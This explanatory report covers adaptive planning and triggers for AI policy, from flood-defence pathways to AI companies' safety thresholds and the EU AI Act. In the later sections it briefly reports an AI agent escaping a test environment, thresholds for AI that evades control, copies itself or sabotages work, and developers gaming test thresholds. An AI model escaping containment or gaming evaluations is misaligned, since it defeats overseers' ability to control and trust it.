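Water managers can use robust decision making because they have working models of rivers and reservoirs. Besides the Colorado study, *Technical Policy Briefing Notes* describes an application to a Southern California water agency, whose 25-year plan had relied on central projections of supply and demand. Planners for AI have mostly adopted the ideas without comparable models. Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that work across many futures, but they sort those policies by judgement and don't simulate them.

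No model with well-tested inputs connects what AI can do with its effects on society. The best-known quantitative models of AI, such as one that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimate when very capable AI will arrive. Small teams built them, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. Some of the inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, are uncertain by several powers of ten. To compare policies, a model would also have to estimate what a subsidy, a safety rule or a limit on chips would change.

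A model can be useful without making accurate predictions. Lempert and colleagues needed a model that could produce a wide range of plausible futures, and never expected it to forecast the right one. They decided against using International Futures, a respected global model, because it assumed that markets would go on allocating resources effectively. It could not produce a future in which markets and institutions broke down, so it could not test a policy meant to prevent that. A labour model that assumes displaced workers eventually find similar jobs would have the same fault, because retraining would succeed every time the ministry ran it.

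Using several models with different assumptions reduces this danger, and Lempert continues to recommend it. The ministry could start much smaller, with five speeds of adoption, five rates of rehiring, four dates for the first large job losses and three levels of tax revenue. These give 300 futures, which a spreadsheet can handle. If the lowest rate of rehiring is close to zero, the results would show which combinations exhaust the ministry's budget, though not what will happen.

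## How is a plan designed so that it can change course?

Lempert and colleagues' most robust policy, Safety Valve, relaxed its target when costs passed a limit. Planners can extend this idea by setting out a sequence of policies and the conditions for moving from each one to the next. Water planners in the Netherlands and London developed this approach for problems that unfold over decades. With AI, a government may have only months to act, so the timing of each decision matters much more.

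### Finding where each action stops working

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combined two older methods. One grew out of the US Army's assumption-based planning, with its signposts and hedging actions. The other mapped possible sequences of actions.

The combined method starts with a measurable definition of success. For the water supply and flood defences of the Rhine delta, success meant no floods for a hundred years and a water shortage no more than about once every ten years. Analysts then find each action's *tipping point*, the conditions in which it no longer meets that definition. A dyke's tipping point, for example, is a particular water level. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's "sell-by date". It differs between scenarios and only has to be roughly right, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.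 Separating the tipping point from its date helps because people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on how much water would come over the dyke at a given sea level.

The next step is to draw a diagram that resembles a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and the stations show where planners can change to another line. In one example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D last the full century in every scenario, C does in all but one, and B lasts only about five years. If C is much cheaper than A, it may be the best choice, as long as planners can still change to A or D if that one scenario occurs. A scorecard next to the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes.

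Planners choose two to four preferred routes that reflect different values. They decide what to do immediately, what to do now to keep later options open, and what to postpone. Then they choose signposts and triggers. When a trigger is reached, they may correct the plan, or reassess it completely if its basic assumptions have failed.

In the Rhine case, the existing arrangements for the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water, would last about 30 years, and modest improvements would add another ten. After that the government could let the lake rise with the sea and build higher dykes, or keep the lake at its present level and pump out the excess water. If it chose pumps to prevent floods, it could no longer raise the lake to store more water for droughts. Separate studies of floods and droughts could easily have missed this lock-in.

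Haasnoot and colleagues offered the case only as a first, tentative test. They based the sell-by dates on expert judgement and preliminary modelling, and assumed that the climate and the economy would change at a steady rate. That assumption would be much riskier for AI.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has kept storm tides out of the city since the early 1980s. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which runs it, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100, but planners could adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). They couldn't wait to see how high the water rose, because a major change to the defences takes an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to a case study by GIZ (2024), the German development agency.

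*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), a conference paper on the estuary, describes how each measure in the plan has a lead time and a decision point, and how planners must review the plan if an indicator departs significantly from what they assumed. The ten indicators include sea level, the condition of the flood walls, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. The agency checks them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

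Barrier closures show how a signpost connects to an action. The agency closes the gates when it expects a tide to come over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, it must close them more often, and above an average of 50 closures a year it would struggle to keep the barrier reliable. Before then, it must raise the upstream walls so that it can let higher tides through. The agency decides in advance how high the walls will be after each round of raising, and changes only the date.

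The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), its ten-year monitoring review, reports that the Thames Barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. In most years it had closed five times or fewer. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off, but closures vary so much with storms and tidal cycles that the agency still saw no statistically significant increase by 2020. Averaging closures over multiple years avoided a false alarm, though it would also delay the warning if closures really were increasing.

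In 2023 the agency revised several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the upstream walls | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | By 2070 | By 2070 |
| Time to plan higher walls downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

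The agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level, which was a reason to raise the upstream walls sooner. But it kept the 2070 deadline for the new barrier and only moved the decision earlier, to allow enough time for planning and approval. It had also underestimated how long the downstream walls would take to plan. So the first plan was partly wrong about how quickly people could decide and build, as well as about sea level.

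The revision also reopened the choice of barrier, because the two options favoured in the first plan had lost some of their advantage over the others. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists the seven options still open, from upgrading the present barrier to building a new one downstream with locks for ships. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, in an area where land is in great demand.

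In August 2026, officials told ministers that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates are closing more often than expected, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Greenwich Wire (2026). The replacement would cost at least £20 billion, according to IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. The present plan allows 30 years between the decision and a working barrier. At that pace, London should have decided in 2020 if it needs a new barrier by 2050, and must decide by 2030 if it needs one by 2060. The planned decision in 2040 would be early enough only if the old barrier lasted until 2060 and the work took 20 years. The agency will reassess the options by 2030, and it may have to choose one then.

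The plan has worked fairly well for revising dates, since the agency could bring a large project forward by 15 years without starting again. The agency hasn't yet had to make the plan's most expensive switch. It also maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defences, or 39 percent by length, so it relies on many other owners to act, and even good signposts achieve little if those owners have neither the money nor the duty to respond.

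### How early must a trigger come?

At Southend, near the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, it rises 18 millimetres in the five years between reviews. Over the same period, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows more than 32,000-fold.

When the labour ministry expected unemployment to rise by a fixed number of points a year, it could find its trigger by subtraction. For a capability that keeps doubling, it has to divide. If the capability doubles every *d* months and a response takes *L* months, it will double *L/d* times before the response is ready. The highest safe trigger is therefore:

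trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose officials want a response in place before AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of work. (The danger level is invented.)

| Response time, L | Doubling time, d | Divide by | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 7 months | 11 | 15 hours |
| 24 months | 4 months | 64 | 2.5 hours |
| 4 months | 7 months | 1.5 | 108 hours |
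| 4 months | 4 months | 2 | 80 hours |

METR's time horizon had passed 2.5 hours by December 2025. If the horizon doubles every four months, a government that begins a two-year response in December 2026 is at least a year late. If it had prepared the response and needed only four months, it could wait until the horizon reached 80 hours and would know much more about the danger by then. It would need better tests, though, because METR's existing tasks can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours. To allow for the possible 2.3-fold error in reported horizons, a cautious official would lower the trigger to about 35 hours.

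The response time has to include the wait until somebody checks the figures. With annual reviews, AI could pass the trigger the day after a review, and nobody would respond for a year. The prepared response would then take 16 months instead of four, so the factor would rise from 2 to 16 and the trigger would fall from 80 hours to 10, which would remove most of the benefit of preparing. With monthly checks, the trigger would be about 67 hours. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, much as quantitative investors do.

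The formula assumes a constant pace. If officials set a trigger for seven-month doublings and the doubling time then falls to four months, their 24 months of warning shrink to less than 14. If the first doubling after the trigger takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the capability doubles almost nine times in 24 months, compared with six at a constant four-month pace. The trigger for the two-year response would then have to be more than 400 times below the dangerous level. The four-month response would still need a factor of only 2, because the pace would have had almost no time to accelerate. A government that can respond quickly therefore depends much less on forecasting the pace correctly.

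### An illustrative pathway for displaced workers

The labour ministry can now draw up a pathway of its own. All the figures here are invented. The ministry defines success as getting help to every displaced worker within a month, and 12,500 people a month currently apply for it. It has three possible actions:

| Action | Tipping point | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with ordinary unemployment benefit | 50,000 applications a month | Already running |
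| Income support that depends on past earnings | 200,000 applications a month | 24 months, or 6 once the payment system exists |
| Flat payments through the tax system | The government can no longer afford them | 4 months |

The ministry doesn't know how fast applications will grow, so it works out the sell-by dates for three futures:

| Future | Applications double every | Retraining fails after | Income support fails after |
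|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 36 months | 6 years | 12 years |
| Middle | 12 months | 2 years | 4 years |
| Fast | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |

In the slow future, the ministry can wait four years before starting work on income support. In the middle one, it has to start today. In the fast one, even if the ministry starts today, the new system will reach its limit in the month it opens, and only flat payments can help in time.

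The ministry's first step is therefore to start building the payment system and prepare the flat payments. It should also check whether the system could handle more than 200,000 applications, which it might not have considered if it had looked only at the middle future. It can switch from retraining to either form of support, and from income support to flat payments. Switching back may be hard, because anyone who would receive less under the earlier policy would object. The ministry could therefore become locked into flat payments, so it might ask parliament to give them an end date.

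The trigger for flat payments needs some care. If applications double every six months and the payments take four months to start, the formula gives a trigger of about 31,500 applications a month. But applications will reach that number in the slow future too, two years before retraining fails, and the ministry would then start an expensive scheme much too early. It can avoid this by calculating how much time is left:

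months left = d × log₂(tipping point ÷ present level)

At 31,500 applications, retraining is two-thirds of a doubling away from its limit, which leaves 24 months in the slow future but only four in the fast one. The ministry should switch once the time left is down to its lead time plus any delay in the figures. Like the Environment Agency, it keeps the tipping point fixed and recalculates when it will be reached.

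With this trigger, the ministry has to estimate the pace from recent data, so it could mistake one large bankruptcy for an acceleration. An average over six months would smooth out such events, but in the fast future, applications double in that time. The ministry could instead look at which employers are dismissing people, and postpone the switch if most of the increase comes from one firm.

### Matching triggers to policies

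The ministry starts paying when people lose their jobs, regardless of what AI can do in tests. For security, Sarma and colleagues advise acting on what AI can do in tests, because a dangerous model can do great damage before many people use it. AI developers do the same when they tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

To follow this advice, governments need access to models before release and staff who can test them. The testers must also consider whether existing safeguards would still stop an attacker who used the model.

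Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the advice on jobs assumes disruption takes years. To prepare for faster disruption, the ministry could use both kinds of evidence. If independent tests showed that AI could settle disputed insurance claims as well as experienced staff, the ministry could start checking applications every week and rehearse the flat payments. It would still wait for applications to rise before paying anyone.

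The policy areas also overlap. The same test result may worry security officials and lead a research agency to invest more, so departments need to share results even if they respond to different triggers.

### Automatic responses or reviews?

A trigger can start a response automatically, or it can require officials to meet and decide. Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a strategic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks whose designers expected them to stay hard for years, yet no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

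AI results on the knowledge test MMLU support this warning. If a government had promised in 2020 to begin emergency income support once AI came within five points of human experts on that test, GPT-4 would have triggered the payments in 2023, when there were no mass redundancies to justify them.

But the history that Sarma and colleagues describe can also support binding triggers. Governments hadn't committed to any response when AI passed those exams, so their inaction shows how easily a government can let a milestone pass when nothing obliges it to act, not that binding commitments fail. Reviews also take time, and if a capability doubles every four months, it nearly triples during a six-month review. Companies or departments that would lose from a response have an incentive to prolong the argument over whether to act. A binding trigger settles much of that argument beforehand, when nobody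 knows exactly who will lose.

However, a binding trigger gives people a stronger reason to manipulate the measure. A developer that would lose access to a market at a certain test score has an incentive to submit a model that scores just below that threshold.

The choice should depend largely on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose a false alarm costs *F* and a missed alarm costs *M*. On average, it is worth acting when the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

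F ÷ (F + M)

If the ministry hires staff and tests the flat payments unnecessarily, it loses £100 million. If it fails to prepare and needs the payments, the delay costs £1.9 billion. It should therefore prepare when the chance of needing them is above 5 percent. Starting the payments unnecessarily might also cost £1.9 billion, which would raise the threshold for starting them to 50 percent. The ministry could make the preparations automatic and leave the payments to a quick decision by ministers.

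The Environment Agency's practice fits this reasoning. Closing the barrier is close to automatic, since the agency does it whenever the forecast tide, with an allowance for error, is too high for the upstream walls. It can open the gates again afterwards. But every unnecessary closure takes time away from maintenance, so the agency wants every tide forecast to be accurate to within 20 centimetres by 2040. The agency relies on reviews to decide whether to build a new £20 billion barrier, since nobody would want a single high tide to commit London to one.

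A very early trigger will produce more false alarms. If officials have to act when a capability is still a factor of 64 below the dangerous level, progress may well stop before the capability reaches that level. After two expensive false alarms, a minister may ignore a third alarm. If officials can wait until the capability is only a factor of 2 away, far fewer alarms will be false. Spending money to shorten the ministry's lead time therefore makes both kinds of mistake less likely.

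Another option falls between an automatic response and an open-ended review. When the number of months left falls to the ministry's lead time, the tax authority could immediately begin setting up the flat payments. They would start four months later unless the minister cancelled them and published the reasons. The minister could still cancel the payments if the alarm proved false, but a deadlocked committee could no longer delay them.

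The rule also has to cover missing data. If a developer refuses access to a model, or a test becomes so easy that it no longer measures progress, officials may never learn that AI has reached the trigger. Until they have a reliable measurement, they should make inexpensive preparations as though it had.

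## What happened when AI developers tied safeguards to capability thresholds?

AI companies have been trying out triggers on themselves since 2023. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model can do X, the developer will hold it back until safeguards Y are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would first have to stop users from getting that guidance and thieves from copying the model.

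Holden Karnofsky made a well-known case for these commitments in 2024 at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and joined Anthropic the following year. He argued that people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that expects no danger gives up little by signing, because it must add the expensive safeguards only if the capability appears.

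### The first promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. It gave a detailed description of ASL-3, for models that could help people make biological weapons, but left ASL-4 and above largely blank. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's own wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was a little softer. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the safety procedures.

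OpenAI followed in December 2023 with one threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* welcomed this distinction. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published its framework, and 16 companies jointly promised at an AI summit in Seoul that each would publish the thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable. They also promised that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

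Anthropic had tried to build in some lead time. Its tests were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the danger level in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold margin gives about ten months of warning, or five if progress is twice as fast.

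Anthropic never got this buffer to work properly. In October 2024 it admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, that some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that one round had finished three days late. It replaced the fixed buffer with a general requirement to show that models are far enough from each threshold, because nobody could yet measure the distance with confidence. It also allowed up to six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, to avoid rushed work. These reasons are reasonable, but a six-month gap could use up more than half of a ten-month warning.

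Anthropic also dropped its first policy's automatic requirement for stricter safeguards on a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Under the revised policy, such a model would only prompt more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the ability wasn't dangerous enough at the level it had specified.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. They include software that scans users' requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones, rewards for people who find ways around it, and tighter security against theft of the model. The activation is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can work. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to develop better blocking software, that the cost was reasonable, and that some other companies have since adopted similar defences.

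But the threshold was much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company therefore introduced the safeguards as a precaution. This was a sensible response to an uncertain measurement, and fairly easy because the safeguards were affordable and Anthropic could still release its models.

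In the same month, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the standard just as the company had to meet it.

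### The end of the unconditional pause

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching a threshold that would be harder to deal with. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published a new policy that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

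Anthropic gave several reasons. Ambiguous test results had not persuaded other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, since a RAND study had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose.

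It also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

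| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such safeguards to more uses | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
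| People rely on AI so heavily that it could sabotage their work and make a later catastrophe likelier | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that it won't do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research | Improve security, monitoring and testing, and report the results | Make a strong argument that state-backed teams, company insiders and the AI itself won't cause a catastrophe |

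Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold in the last row. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

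Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitor is careless, or in which nobody knows how careful the others are. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such a case, but a firm promise to pause would also put it at the greatest disadvantage there.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development too. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

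OpenAI also said it may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It adopted this clause ten months before Anthropic made its own allowance for competition, and the clause drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more cautious than the other developer. Standards could still fall even if every company kept that last promise, because each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least cautious developer.

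Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the 2025 version of its framework, they cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and AI that evades human control. The company sets a lower "alert threshold" for its tests, so it has time to respond before a model reaches the critical level. The alert threshold follows the same idea as Anthropic's abandoned buffer and depends on the same uncertain measurements.

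### How Anthropic's research threshold was crossed

Under Anthropic's policy, AI crosses the threshold for automated research if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A doubling means two years of normal progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

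Anthropic revised this definition twice within months of rewriting its policy. In April 2026 it specified that the pace of progress must double, not the productivity of researchers. The distinction matters because even METR's lower limit for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, about twofold, would have met a productivity threshold. In July Anthropic added that the threshold doesn't apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not runaway. Both changes made the definition more precise, but also harder to meet than some readers would have thought.

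In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

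METR's staff read both versions and agreed, in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of 15 July, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. They calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Their criticism was more about candour than arithmetic, since most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

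Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing Anthropic made with the American securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

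Acting on expected progress makes sense, because by the time test scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. If the threshold was crossed by mid-July, Anthropic declared it almost four months late. At twice the normal pace, that delay would cover nearly eight months of ordinary progress. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. Anthropic hasn't published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and METR couldn't discuss the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

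### What the crossing changed

Once the threshold was met, Anthropic's policy called for the following:

- Ambitious research projects to protect its models against the best-funded attackers
- Complete records of important AI development work, which AI then searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems
- Systematic tests of whether Claude behaves as intended
- Internal testers who are better at getting past the company's safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programmes combined
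- Risk reports on this work, with review by at least one independent outside expert

None of this obliges Anthropic to slow down, and the company had already launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic finished the work on internal testing on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of its target, though that goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

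The remaining promises to delay don't seem to apply. OpenAI's best model had roughly tied Anthropic's by mid-November, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor was close. After the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Anthropic would also struggle to show that every competitor had the danger under control.

Anthropic must arrange a full outside review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. But it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, so it could argue that none of its present models is highly capable and so the requirement does not yet apply. The next risk report, due by February 2027, should show how the company interprets the requirement.

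The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, only if their case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other developers. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if AI didn't start improving itself, so the people who judge whether this threshold is dangerous also depend on crossing it.

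### A shared limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers limit how far AI surpasses people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI within these limits, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

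They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text. If a model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two pieces that actually came next, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and its perplexity would be the reciprocal, 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a *minimum* perplexity.

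Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but raised three objections. First, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's o3, for example, is far more capable than GPT-4o but has about the same perplexity. Second, Kaplan thought the measure was easy to game, because a developer might leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data and so get a worse score without making the model much less useful. Third, a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't capture.

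Altman and Brockman partly avoid these problems by making the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the proposal, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what the proposal would require today. Still, the proposal addresses the problem that no company wants to stop alone, which led Anthropic to give up its promise.

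To apply shared limits, companies would also need to measure in the same way. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may not want to track or disclose how much of their research AI does, for fear of competitors, regulators and bad publicity. They suggest that companies agree on a common standard, possibly with help from governments.

### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic describes its policy as a living document and considers a realistic promise more useful than one it can't keep. Many outsiders think it broke its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

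Some of the revisions look like learning. Anthropic found that it couldn't measure its buffer and that one of its thresholds was too low, so it changed both. Dropping the promise to pause was mainly a retreat, although Anthropic announced it openly and gave its reasons. It justified the change by describing a world in which careful developers stop while careless ones race ahead, but conceded in the policy itself that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had learned that keeping the promise would require large sacrifices, not that its models were safer than it had thought, and it dropped the promise just as those models were getting close to the threshold.

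The company's argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. If a threshold requires security that nobody knows how to provide, a promise to wait for it could mean leaving the race indefinitely. But in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. According to Constantin, OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost", but two months later it was still level with Anthropic. Although an incident caused that pause rather than a capability threshold, it shows that a leading company can stop for a while on its own. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, while it dealt with an urgent problem.

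The weaker policy may have helped by making it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. If that declaration had obliged the company to stop training, its executives would have had a strong reason to keep concluding that their models fell just short, and the evidence was ambiguous enough to support that conclusion. A strict commitment is therefore of limited use if the company it binds also decides whether the threshold has been reached.

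Outside reviewers could take over that judgement, but so far Anthropic has controlled what they can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though the company didn't remove anything from it. Anthropic did remove key evidence from the published version of METR's later study of research acceleration.

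## How do AI laws provide for their own revision?

Anthropic rewrote its thresholds several times in 2026 without anyone else's consent. A law can bind companies that would rather not comply, but it is harder to change, so legislators must decide in advance who may revise which parts of it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses most of the available tools for revision. The European Commission, which proposes and carries out EU law, can change some details itself. Other changes need approval from the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

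| Tool | Who can change what | How fast | Safeguard against abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | The Commission reports on the bans and the high-risk list, but only a new law can change the bans | Every year | The report goes to Parliament and Council |
| Power to amend details | The Commission can change the compute threshold and the list of high-risk uses | Three to six months after it notifies the other two | Either can block a change or withdraw the power |
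| Expiry date | The Commission's power to amend runs for five years at a time | Renews automatically | Either can refuse the renewal |
| Standards outside the statute | Standards bodies write the technical detail | Whenever they finish | A standard gains legal effect only when the EU publishes a reference to it |
| Trial regime | Companies test new systems under supervision | During the trial | The authority must first agree to a plan |

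The expiry date in the table is weak because the power continues unless somebody objects. A true *sunset clause* ends a rule unless legislators vote to keep it. That forces a decision, but it also lets opponents end a useful rule by doing nothing.

### The EU's compute threshold

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations, according to *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide. Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to society as a whole. The text still gave this figure in September 2026.

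The compute used for frontier models grows four- to sixfold a year, so a threshold that only the largest model reaches today would be 1,000 to 8,000 times too low to single out the largest model in five years. The Commission can raise the threshold, but better training methods allow developers to reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold that keeps up with the frontier would exempt models as capable as those that first worried legislators. A single threshold therefore cannot identify both the newest models and the dangerous ones. The Act partly solves this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

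The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, restates the procedure for changing such details. Parliament and Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The largest training runs would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 in that time. That is tolerable for a threshold that the Commission could revise every year, so the procedure is fast enough as long as someone starts it.

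The Commission has less freedom with the list of high-risk uses. It can add a use only if the use belongs to one of eight areas that legislators chose, such as employment or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as those already listed. To remove a use, it must show that the use is no longer high-risk and that removing it would not leave people less protected. These limits stop the Commission from rewriting the law by itself, but they could also stop it from adding a dangerous use that falls outside the eight areas.

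### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its first yearly review under the AI Act, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. For the review, it consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies and others, and examined 3,791 incidents in an OECD database compiled mostly from news reports. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws.

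The incident data ended in May 2025, a year before the report appeared. Time horizons had been doubling every three to seven months, so they may have doubled two to four times in that year. One member state suggested a ban on AI intended for developing or spreading harmful software. The Commission thought existing laws seemed sufficient and marked the subject for further monitoring.

Most member states saw no need to change either list, mainly because they had little experience with the Act. Authorities couldn't enforce the bans until August 2026, and the high-risk rules hadn't started. Early reviews often have little evidence to draw on, but if officials wait for evidence about how a rule works, they may learn too late that it covers the wrong things.

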